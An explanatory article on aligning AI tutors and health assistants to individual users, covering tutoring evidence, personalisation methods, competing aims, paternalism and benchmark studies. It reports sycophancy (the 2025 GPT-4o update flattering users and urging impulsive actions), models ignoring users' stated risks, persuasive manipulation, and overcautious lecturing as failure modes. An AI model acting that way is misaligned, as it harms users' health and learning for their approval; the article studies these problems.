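# Whether AI tutors and health assistants can be aligned to individual users, and how that is evaluated

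## What AI tutors and health assistants are and how they adapt to one person

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student learn by discussing the student's work. An AI health assistant answers people's questions about symptoms, test results, medicines and habits. Most current tutors and assistants run on a large language model, which is software trained on an enormous amount of text to write replies to the text it receives. Without further information, the model cannot distinguish a nervous beginner from an expert, or a healthy adult from a kidney patient. Developers therefore add features that adapt the reply to the person asking, and they present the result as a personal tutor or health companion.

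Personalisation means changing what an assistant says or does based on information about the person using it. A tutor that mentions a child's favourite football team in every algebra problem has personalised its lessons, but the child may not learn more algebra as a result. Alignment, a term from AI safety research, means making an AI system act on the goals and interests that people want it to serve. Personalised alignment is stricter than personalisation because the adaptation must make the assistant serve one person's goals, values and interests, within limits that hold for everyone.

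A fourteen-year-old solving 3(x − 4) = 18 might rewrite it as 3x − 4 = 18 and get x = 22/3, which is wrong. A general chatbot that receives only the equation will solve it for her (x = 10). A tutor that also has her working can identify that she multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4, and ask her what the 3 applies to. With a month of her earlier work, it could estimate whether this was a slip or a habit, which should change how much it explains. Khan Academy, an American education nonprofit, builds a chatbot tutor called Khanmigo roughly along these lines. *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, by Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, describes a version that can access the problem on the student's screen and asks the student to explain how they reached an answer.

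Suppose a 68-year-old man asks why he has felt dizzy on standing up for the past week. A general answer will list dehydration, low blood pressure and several kinds of medicine, and say when to see a doctor. If the assistant can also see his medical records, and they show that his doctor raised the dose of his blood-pressure tablets ten days ago, it can begin with that as the most likely cause and suggest a call to the surgery. But if he stopped taking the tablets months ago and nobody updated the list, the personalised answer could be worse than the general one. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a medication may stay on the record after the patient stops taking it.

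### From Bloom's tutors to ChatGPT Health

The hope behind AI tutors is much older than chatbots. *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984) drew on experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. In these experiments, children in grades four, five and eight studied either probability or cartography in 11 lessons over three weeks. Some children sat in an ordinary class of about 30. Others had the same kind of class plus "mastery learning", meaning regular short tests followed by correction of what they had missed. The rest had a good tutor, either alone or in groups of two or three. The experiments were randomised trials, meaning that children were assigned to a kind of teaching at random. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can credit a later difference in scores to the teaching.

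The tutored children finished about two standard deviations above the ordinary class. A standard deviation (SD) effect is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores. On a test with a spread of 10 points, an effect of 0.15 SD is 1.5 points and an effect of 2 SD is 20 points. Twenty points would put the average tutored child above 98% of the ordinary class. Bloom thought one-to-one tutoring "too costly for most societies to bear on a large scale", and the problem in the title was to find ways of teaching groups that would do as well. (Sigma is the usual symbol for a standard deviation.)

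Later researchers found much smaller effects. The policy scholar Paul von Hippel went back to the two dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024) and found that the 2 SD result was real but did not come from tutoring alone. Tutored children who scored below 80% or 90% on a quiz got feedback and then another quiz, which by Burke's account gave them about an hour more instruction a week than the ordinary class. Mastery learning, which used the extra quizzes without a tutor, produced about 1.1 SD, so roughly half of the 2 SD effect came from testing and feedback. The tutors also had special training, and the final test covered only three weeks of material that was new to everyone, which makes large effects easier to get. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies, which von Hippel cites, found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on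 broad standardised ones.

*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), the largest meta-analysis so far, points the same way. It combined 265 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among large American programmes judged by standardised tests, which are closer to what a school system would buy, the effect fell to 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, these three effects are gains of 4.2, 2.1 and 1.6 points. Larger programmes tended to have more students per tutor and provide less tutoring per student, and there was some evidence that they were also delivered less well. Software would avoid the shortage of tutors, but the quality of delivery might still fall at scale. The study excluded computer programs that worked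 without a human tutor, so its figures are not evidence about AI tutors, but they are a much more sensible benchmark for them than 2 SD. Von Hippel suggests that a third of a standard deviation, at low cost and on a broad test, would be a triumph.

By then the older number had already become part of the case for AI. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI approached Khan and gave his nonprofit, Khan Academy, early access to GPT-4, which it used to build Khanmigo. WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a story by the education news site Chalkbeat, describes what followed. In a 2023 TED talk, Khan spoke of "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". The reasoning in Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* is that Bloom showed what a tutor can do, cost kept tutors from most children, and AI could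 remove that cost. Khan has since acknowledged that many students barely used the first version.

Health assistants have no founding experiment of this kind. Their makers argue that doctors have little time and that a patient's information is scattered across clinics and apps. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, it said that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT, at first for a small group from a waiting list, where American users could connect medical records. Testers had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the version that OpenAI released to American adults on 23 July could use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into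 consumer health* adds that this version connects to hospitals that use the Epic and Oracle Health record systems, and that weekly health users numbered over 300 million by then. Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026) reports that the product reached Android phones in November.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health supports medical care and that people should not use it for diagnosis or treatment, but the man with the dizziness is asking for something close to a diagnosis. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes an outside test in which the January version advised less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies.

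### Ways of fitting a system to a person

The simplest method is to write instructions. A language model's reply depends on its prompt, the text it receives before answering, which usually includes more than the user's question. A developer can add standing instructions, such as to help with homework without giving the answer, and users can often add their own. The January version of ChatGPT Health accepted custom instructions about what to focus on, which sensitive topics to avoid and how to frame a reply. Writing instructions takes almost no effort, and users can change their own whenever they like. But instructions contain only what somebody thought to write. The algebra student could write that she is bad at fractions, which may not be true, and she can't describe a misconception she doesn't know she has.

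Memory saves users from repeating themselves. The software keeps notes from earlier conversations and adds relevant ones to later prompts. *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page for the product, gives the example of a user who mentions wanting to sleep better because of an early work schedule. ChatGPT can bring that goal into later conversations about sleep or daily routine. It does not create memories directly from synced medical data, so its memories contain the software's interpretation of what came up in conversation. A remark made during one bad week may stay in memory afterward. The software might also confuse one person's health information with another's, for instance when a woman asks about her mother's chest pain, and OpenAI advises users to look into anyone else's health information in a separate account or project.

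Retrieval searches a store of records outside the conversation for items relevant to the question and copies them into the prompt. For a patient, the store might contain lab results, visit summaries, medications, and sleep and activity data from a phone. For a student, it might contain assignments, marks and the syllabus. Retrieval is mainly useful because the user may have forgotten these facts or never understood them. However, the records can be incomplete or out of date. Records from unsupported clinics are missing, some fitness apps do not share their own scores, and medications the patient has stopped taking stay on the list until someone removes them. Users can correct the conditions, medications and family history in their ChatGPT profile, but this does not change the doctor's copy. The search can also miss records that are in the store. OpenAI tells users to add "@Health" to a message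 if ChatGPT doesn't use connected data when they expect it to.

Permissions determine how much a system may retrieve, and they change over time. In July, ChatGPT by default asked before using connected health data. The default is now a looser setting, "Allow low-risk actions", which the user can tighten. Parents can turn off Health on a linked teenager's account.

Tutoring software often has a learner model, a running estimate of what a student knows that the software updates from the student's work. Health assistants mostly lack one. For the girl with the equation, the estimate might be 0.9 for one-step equations and 0.4 for expanding brackets, and the tutor would choose the next problem accordingly. A chatbot without a learner model depends on the student's questions. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat that AI can respond only to what students ask, and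 that students "aren't great at asking questions well". A learner model can detect a weakness that the student couldn't have described. But it uses only work done on the platform, and a copied answer raises the estimate just as an honest one does, while a careless mistake lowers it. Right and wrong answers also don't show whether the girl hopes to be an engineer or only wants to get through Friday's test.

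Instructions, memory, retrieval and learner models change what the language model receives, whereas training on preferences changes the model itself. People rate or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce the kind of answers they preferred. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians, with experience practising across 60 countries, have given feedback on its models' health answers over 600,000 times. This training gives a model a group's judgement about patients in general, such as how urgently to send someone to a doctor or how much to simplify an answer, but no information about an individual such as the man of 68.

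A developer could instead train on one person's ratings, which might capture tastes the person could never put into words. But a rating records what pleased someone at the time, and a student with twelve problems left to do may well prefer the tutor that gives answers. An assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests is called sycophancy, and training on a single user's approval seems likely to make it worse.

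### How evaluators score the result

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, scores replies using rubrics in which physicians set out what a good reply should do. The rubrics cover respect for individual context as well as safety and clarity. When there are thousands of replies to score, researchers often use a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. This is fast and cheap, but the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it scores.

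Either way, the score measures only the assistant's response to a prepared case. A student who reads an excellent explanation of brackets may still get the next equation wrong, and a patient may read sound advice and not follow it. To measure what students learn or what patients do, researchers need randomized trials like Anania's and Burke's, comparing people who get the assistant with people who don't.

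## What it would mean for an assistant to serve one learner or patient well

A trial can measure whether students learn more or patients get better, but someone must first decide that these are the right outcomes to measure. The girl with the equation may care more about getting to bed than about learning. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to define what fitting a language model to one person means and what should limit it.

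Kirk and colleagues define personalised alignment as adapting a model's output to an individual user. A language model writes by estimating the probability of each next word given the words before it, p(next word | words so far). A personalised model also takes the user into account, estimating p(next word | words so far, user). This definition is loose enough that even a tutor that mentions a football team in every problem would count as personally aligned. Kirk and colleagues accept this, and they do not claim that the user would endorse the result on reflection, especially when the system infers preferences from behaviour instead of asking.

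Kirk and colleagues list several benefits for individuals: quicker and more useful answers, respect for the user's values, more control over the software and a sense of being understood. The risks they list are the work of giving feedback, dependence, reinforcement of existing biases, profiling, unhealthy attachment and loss of privacy. Many of the benefits are linked to risks. A tutor that knows a student's level and goals is more useful, and therefore easier to rely on too much. Cheap AI tutoring could narrow the gap between poorer families and those who pay for private tutors, or it could leave poorer families relying on a service worse than a human tutor. Kirk and colleagues drew the list from earlier research on language models, social media and recommender systems, and did not estimate how likely or serious each item is.

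One proposal sets three layers of limits on personalization. Laws come first and rule out some things for everyone, such as child abuse material. Within the law, each provider sets its own policy, for example on whether a model may argue for far-right or far-left views. Users can adapt only what the law and the provider allow, such as reading level and style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, describes a similar arrangement, with a small set of hard rules that no user or developer can change and a larger set of defaults that they can.

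These layers work best when the danger is to other people. A student who has an assistant do her homework breaks no law and mostly harms herself, so the scheme gives little guidance on her case. It also has no layer for teachers, parents or doctors.

### Four things an assistant could aim at

Training on people's preferences often uses a score, r(question, answer), that estimates how good an answer is. The usual method assumes that a rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose 100 students compare a finished solution with a hint, and 70 prefer the solution. The solution then scores about 0.85 higher, and training pushes the model towards giving everyone the solution.

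A personalised score, r(question, answer, user), can differ between students, so the 30 who prefer hints can get them, which is a real improvement for them. But if all 100 would do better on Friday's test after a hint, neither score would reflect that, because the raters reported only which answer they liked. Collecting more ratings from each student would make the estimate of her preferences more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how much she learns.

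So adding the user to the formula doesn't settle what the score should measure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished between a machine that does what someone instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour suggests they prefer, and what fits their interests or values. For tutors and health assistants, four aims matter most. Suppose the 68-year-old man with dizzy spells asks whether he can stop his blood-pressure tablets tonight.

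| Possible aim | In his case | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| What he asks for now | A yes | His rating of the reply |
| What he would want on reflection | To avoid a stroke and still be steady enough to garden | Asking him again after he has learned the risks and had time to think |
| What is good for him | Controlled blood pressure and no falls | Readings, falls and hospital visits over several months |
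| What a responsible third party wants | A phone call before he changes the dose | His doctor's instructions |

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's considered wishes and their good are separate. On one view, a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. On another, health and knowledge are good for people even if they would never want them. Whichever view is right, the two need different evidence in practice, because nobody can observe what a fully informed version of a person would choose.

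Ratings and clicks estimate only what the user wants now. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the preferences people reveal through such choices may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to their circumstances, as when a patient has been in pain for so long that he no longer asks for relief. Users may also rate a reply before its effects are known, so the same patient could approve of a reply and then have a fall two days later.

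OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy at the time.

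Sycophancy is a failure of alignment to a person because a sycophantic assistant follows the person's approval even when it conflicts with their own goals. If the man with the tablets has read that blood-pressure drugs are a fraud, an assistant that agrees with him will please him but raise his risk of a stroke, which he wants to avoid. Giving the assistant more personal information doesn't necessarily prevent this. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the profile of an invented 67-year-old cancer survivor who wanted a letter telling his doctor that he would refuse recommended vaccines. The model mentioned the cancer but wrote the letter without asking which vaccines he meant or what his oncologist thought.

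A different difficulty with aiming at considered wishes is that the person may not have formed them yet. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often come to an assistant with a vague goal and phrase it as a finished instruction. The assistant completes the task, and the person never does the thinking that would have settled what they wanted. One result is what they call "false satisfaction", when an interaction feels successful but works against the person's longer-term goals. One of their main examples is a student who asks for a solved problem set. A record of past conversations may help the assistant see that the student needs an explanation, but, as they point out, the risk is greatest on unfamiliar tasks, where there is little or no record.

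### Why a student may prefer the answer that teaches least

Study methods that feel harder often produce more lasting learning. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, lists testing yourself instead of rereading, spacing out study sessions and mixing different types of problems as examples. Answering a question makes a student process the material more deeply than rereading does.

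Students tend to avoid these methods. *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* describes one explanation, the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis. People judge how well they have learned something partly by how easily it comes to mind, so they take mental effort as a sign of poor learning and choose something easier. The girl can easily follow every line of a finished solution to 3(x − 4) = 18 and conclude that she understands brackets, although she has not had to decide what the 3 applies to. In one classroom trial, students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam.

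Student satisfaction can therefore be a poor guide to teaching, and some direct evidence supports this. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to a workshop where students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, or to one that used ready-made data. Students in the active workshop showed more knowledge and confidence but were no more satisfied, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compared existing classes and found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little.

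But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt that they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures, whereas undergraduates in an earlier experiment felt that they had learned less. The medical students already had degrees and a year of medical school, and may have been better at judging their own learning. So a tutor shouldn't assume that whatever a student dislikes is good for her.

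Difficulty also has to be manageable. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for what a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help. Mathematics teachers call the effort to make sense of a problem that is hard but within reach "productive struggle". *Contemporary pedagogy?* similarly argues that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to respond to it, so a teacher has to keep checking what the learner can do. If the girl can reliably solve one-step equations but is shaky on brackets, a bracket problem with a hint is probably about right, and another page of one-step equations would waste her time. If she were completely lost, a full worked example would help her more than a fifth hint, so a tutor that never gives anyone solutions would also fail her.

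Sometimes a small change in design removes the conflict between what students like and what teaches them. In the experiments in *How to activate students’ natural desire to test themselves*, people mostly chose to reread material rather than take a test on it. When they could ask for hints during the test, they preferred the test by a sizeable margin. They learned more from tests than from rereading, and the hints didn't reduce what they learned. A tutor that offered hints in its tests would need to override its students' choices less often.

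### Four kinds of doctor

Medicine has argued for decades about how far a doctor should follow a patient's wishes. Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, set out four ideals:

- A *paternalistic* doctor acts as a guardian, and assumes that doctor and patient share an objective standard of what is best.
- An *informative* doctor supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice, on the assumption that patients already know their own values.
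- An *interpretive* doctor assumes that those values may be unclear or in conflict, and helps the patient work out what they are.
- A *deliberative* doctor goes further and argues, like a friend or teacher, that some health-related values are more worth having than others. The patient still decides.

The example is a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer who is recently divorced and newly back at work. The treatment facts date from 1992, but the case still shows how much the choice of model of the doctor-patient relationship matters, because four doctors who could all fairly say they were acting for her respond differently. The paternalistic doctor recommends removing the lump followed by radiation, and then presses for chemotherapy. The informative doctor gives her the survival figures and leaves the decision to her. The interpretive doctor hears that she wants to fight the cancer but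 also to rebuild her life, and suggests radiation without chemotherapy. The deliberative doctor urges her to join a trial of chemotherapy, partly for the quality of care and partly because it would help future patients.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative doctor. People have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one, and an assistant that considers only the first desire misunderstands him. On Emanuel and Emanuel's account, autonomy includes examining your own wishes, often with the help of someone who knows you. They also raise serious objections to the deliberative model. Doctors have no special knowledge of how much health should matter compared with everything else in a patient's life, care would vary with the doctor's values, and most patients come for treatment, not moral discussion. In practice,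 both interpretive and deliberative doctors may become paternalistic without noticing.

They allow for exceptions. Paternalism is right in an emergency, when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm. The informative model may be right in a walk-in centre, where doctor and patient meet only once. A chatbot answering a stranger is in much the same position as the walk-in doctor. With several years of the person's records and conversations, it might have enough information to do more, although a list of diagnoses reveals little about what a person values.

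Language models can imitate all four doctors. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style about the same woman, and suggested that patients could choose the style they wanted. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor told her to have the whole breast removed, while the paternalistic doctor in the 1992 paper had recommended against that because survival was the same either way. A model can recommend either treatment in the same confident manner. Because GPT-4 wrote both sides of these conversations, they don't show how real patients would respond.

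OpenAI initially leaned towards the informative model. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its rules, said that the assistant should inform and not influence, and included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which a doctor following the deliberative model could not obey.

### Deferring to the user, and overriding them

One argument for giving people what they ask for is that they know more about their lives than the assistant does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models rarely know a user's full situation. A man may want to stop his tablets because he fell in the bath yesterday and lives alone. Someone asking for a full solution may be a student who has already spent an hour on the problem, or a parent checking her child's work.

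Another argument against an assistant overriding its users for their own good is that this gives one company the power to impose its idea of the good on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. Zohny and colleagues cite IBM's Watson for Oncology as an older example of what they call "machine paternalism". It ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by quality of life, which matters more to some patients.

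Askell and Carlsmith try to avoid both errors in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave. They ask the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. They warn against flattery, but also against lecturing people or giving poor medical answers out of excessive caution. They judge a person's reliance on the model by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the answer changes if they have said they want to improve. This test works well for an adult who signed up to learn Spanish, but it's harder to apply to a student whose school signed her up.

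Respect for individual autonomy is a contestable value. A critique in Lawfare, a law and security publication, describes the constitution's values as Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and objects that they treat the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. In a family that makes medical decisions together, an assistant that keeps asking the patient what she wants favours individual choice over the family's way of deciding.

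The main reply to the charge of paternalism is that an assistant has many options between obeying someone and overruling them. It can tell the man that stopping suddenly may be dangerous, ask what has happened, and offer to help him phone the surgery, while leaving him free to stop. Users can also bind themselves in advance. If a student sets her tutor to "hints only" in September and demands answers in March, the tutor enforces her own rule by holding her to that setting for the rest of the evening, provided she can change it the next day.

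But a persuasive assistant could manipulate a patient while appearing only to discuss the options. Zohny and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was 87% more likely than a human debater to change their minds. Letting patients pick their own style of doctor doesn't solve the problem, because a confident patient might choose the informative style and never have a false belief challenged.

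On balance, I think the assistant should defer to a competent adult, stating its concern clearly once rather than in every reply.

 

### When someone else may decide

Young children cannot make most important decisions for themselves, so their parents decide, and the usual standard is the child's best interests. Asking what the child would want on reflection helps less, because a six-year-old has no settled adult values. An adult with dementia had such values before she became ill, so a proxy can ask what she would have chosen then, and use her best interests where there is no evidence of that.

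Competence grows gradually and depends on the decision. In the Gillick case of 1985, the House of Lords held that a child under 16 in England can consent to medical treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp what it involves. She might be competent to accept a vaccine but not to refuse heart surgery. Courts can override even an older teenager's refusal. In 1992 the Court of Appeal authorised specialist treatment for a 16-year-old with anorexia who had refused it, partly because the illness itself can create a wish not to get better. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults in England and Wales are presumed to have capacity. The test is whether they can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. An unwise choice is not enough to show that they can't.

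An assistant has little basis for making such judgements from typed messages, so companies use age instead. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for all users aged 13 to 17 that put safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline support and call for extra care over disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If OpenAI's age-prediction software can't confidently estimate a user's age, ChatGPT defaults to the under-18 version. Applying the same principles to a 13-year-old and someone a week short of 18 is crude, but it is predictable and doesn't require the software to assess anybody's maturity. An age rule doesn't help adults whose judgement is impaired.

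Adults may also disagree. Suppose the girl's teacher wants her to get only hints, her father wants the homework finished so that she can sleep, and she wants the answers. OpenAI's 2024 draft has a similar case, in which a developer has told a maths tutor to give hints and a 14- or 15-year-old tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The tutor follows the developer's instruction and starts on the first step with the student. That settles which instruction the software follows, but the developer's authority over the child has to come from a teacher or parent.

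A sensible approach would divide authority by subject. The teacher decides what help is fair on an assignment, the parents decide when the tablet goes off, and the child has some say over who hears what she confides. Her safety should take priority over her privacy when she is in serious danger. CDO Magazine reports that OpenAI's rules prohibit advice that would help teenagers conceal unsafe behaviour from parents or caregivers. That rule is reasonable in most homes, but if a parent is the source of the danger, the assistant should direct the child to another adult.

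### A homework request at ten at night

On Thursday, the girl asks her tutor for finished solutions to twelve bracket problems due the next morning. When it offers a hint, she writes that she can't concentrate because she hasn't eaten since yesterday, and that she doesn't want to talk about it.

What she asks for now is twelve solutions and no questions. A tutor that complied would probably get a good rating.

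What she would want on reflection is less clear. She has a test on Friday, so she might prefer to do three problems properly and hand in the rest late. Whether she would welcome a question about food depends on why she hasn't eaten. She could be fasting for religious reasons, getting over a stomach bug, trying to lose weight, or without food at home. If she has an eating disorder, her reflection may be unreliable, for the reason that concerned the court in 1992.

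She would benefit from eating, sleeping and learning what the 3 applies to, in roughly that order. The tutor should ask one plain question about what is going on, avoid talking about calories or weight, and encourage her to tell an adult she trusts. If she says she has fainted or can't keep water down, she needs medical help that night.

Her teacher wants honest work and would probably accept three problems she did herself instead of twelve she copied. Her parents would want to know that she isn't eating. The tutor's developer may have told it to discuss only algebra, and a tutor that followed that instruction literally would ignore the most important thing she wrote.

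One reply can satisfy most of these aims, although the student may well rate it badly. The tutor could ask about the food first, suggest that she eat something if she can, offer to do one problem with her afterwards, and help her write to her teacher for more time.

The hardest question is whether anyone should tell her parents. If she mentions a missed meal once and shows no other warning signs, urging her to speak to someone herself is probably enough, because a tutor that reported every missed meal would teach children to stop mentioning them. The case for alerting an adult becomes strong if she has fainted or if she says the same thing for three weeks, a pattern that a tutor without memory would miss. The tutor should tell her before it alerts anyone. If she is missing meals because there is no food at home or because she is afraid of someone there, the tutor should alert an adult at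 her school.

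## Tests on written user profiles and simulated conversations

Researchers can turn a case like the girl's homework request into a test. They write a description of a user and a message the user might send, give the message to a model, and have a person or another model score the reply. Because the user is fictional, researchers can repeat the message hundreds of times, change one fact about the sender, or try situations that would be dangerous with a real child.

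The result depends heavily on who sees the description of the user. When only the judge sees it, the test measures whether a general answer happens to suit that person. Showing it to the model as well tests how well the model uses it. Some researchers instead give the model no description at first and have it question a simulated user, usually a second language model playing the person from a script.

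### One answer, scored with and without the user's details

Most benchmarks of medical and teaching quality contain no hidden description of the user. HealthBench's rubrics can reward a reply for respecting the patient's context, but only if that context appears in the conversation. If the 68-year-old man never mentions his blood-pressure tablets, a reply that ignores them can still get full marks. Tutoring tests can have the same limit. An evaluator could show a model the girl's line 3x − 4 = 18 and check whether the reply finds the mistake with the brackets. A model could pass by responding well to this one piece of work, even if it would teach her badly over a term.

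Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a judge can miss in this way. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and used OpenAI models to pick out the requests for advice and condense them into general questions. They then chose 48 questions by hand, six on each of eight themes. One question was what someone should do to lose weight if they don't like gyms. None contained personal details.

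The team then recruited people with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice, and asked them to write profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 facts, including age, income, savings, health and family situation. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as poverty, isolation and chronic illness. The team kept 72 profiles, three for each level of vulnerability on each theme.

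GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. OpenAI's o3 model then judged the answers in two ways. In context-blind scoring, it considered a generic user. In context-aware scoring, it also had the profile of the person who would act on the advice. Both times it rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of the harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, such as warnings and referrals to a professional. Fixed rules combined these ratings into an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The average scores for health advice were:

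| Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. For the most vulnerable users, the scores for the same answers fell by about two points. Scores for financial advice fell almost as far, from between 4.62 and 5.04 to between 2.86 and 3.22. For the least vulnerable users, scores rose a little, because general advice is more cautious than a healthy person with savings needs it to be.

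One of the highly vulnerable profiles describes a 17-year-old in Detroit who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. When asked how to lose weight without a gym, a model recommended eating less, weighing oneself regularly and measuring the waist. That advice would be reasonable for many adults, but tracking her body like this could cause her to relapse. The answer suggested only at the end that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional. The judge scored the answer 5 without her profile and no more than 3 with it.

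The direction of this result is easy to believe, but its size is less certain. The instructions for context-aware scoring allowed the judge to score a point lower than the other rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and a point higher for users with strong resources. That allowance could account for up to half of the two-point fall. Kempermann and colleagues also did not formally check o3's scores against ratings by clinicians or financial advisers. They refined the judge's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, and they call the study exploratory. They take some reassurance from finding the same pattern for three models in two subjects, but all of those results came from one judge with one set of instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judge was right.

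### Giving the assistant some of the facts

The models in that study had no way of knowing about the anorexia. Since people often say something about themselves when they ask for advice, Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study in which each question came with one, three or five of the 14 facts. They ordered the facts for each theme using two rankings. Ten professionals ranked the facts by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The rankings were surprisingly close. On health themes, the two top fives shared 4.5 facts on average.

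Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4 when the prompt included five facts. When the facts came in the professionals' order, the average gap between context-blind and context-aware scores on health questions narrowed from 2.22 to 1.44 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.14 to 1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On money questions, the gap fell by roughly half or more, to between 0.71 and 0.89 points.

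The gap may have failed to close for several reasons, which the study can't separate. Five facts may be too few, since the judge still had nine that the model lacked, and these clients were vulnerable because several problems combined. Or the model may have had the important facts and given much the same advice anyway. The remaining gap is also about as large as the one-point deduction that the judge's instructions allowed, so part of it may have nothing to do with the answers.

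A developer could have the assistant ask every user for the most important facts, but the professionals didn't always agree on what those were. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. The users' survey answers may also overstate what they would disclose in a real conversation.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found a similar problem with models that accept pictures. They paired 584 photographs that people had posted online with generated questions and hidden user profiles, making 5,181 scenarios. For example, someone with a nut allergy might send a photo of a dessert. Eight models, including GPT-5, answered without first asking about the user 86% to 99% of the time. Without the profile, no model averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any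 of 12 subject areas, and all of them scored substantially higher with it. Some difference was inevitable, because one of the five parts of the score was whether the advice suited the individual, which is very hard to achieve without information about them. The failure to ask is better evidence of a fault in the models, because they could have asked.

A model may not act on a fact even when the user has stated it. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on five scenarios of 337 cases each. In every case, the user mentioned a severe allergy, phobia, trauma or physical limitation, asked some trivia questions, and then asked whether to do something that would be risky for them in particular. In a typical case, the user had a peanut allergy and asked about eating pad thai.

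On average, the models took the risk into account 75.1% of the time. When the user added that somebody close to them loved the activity, the average fell by 22.4 points, and with three such people it fell to 43.2%. Adding three people with unrelated tastes lowered the average much less, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the fall. Other people's enthusiasm seems to have led the models to ignore the user's safety.

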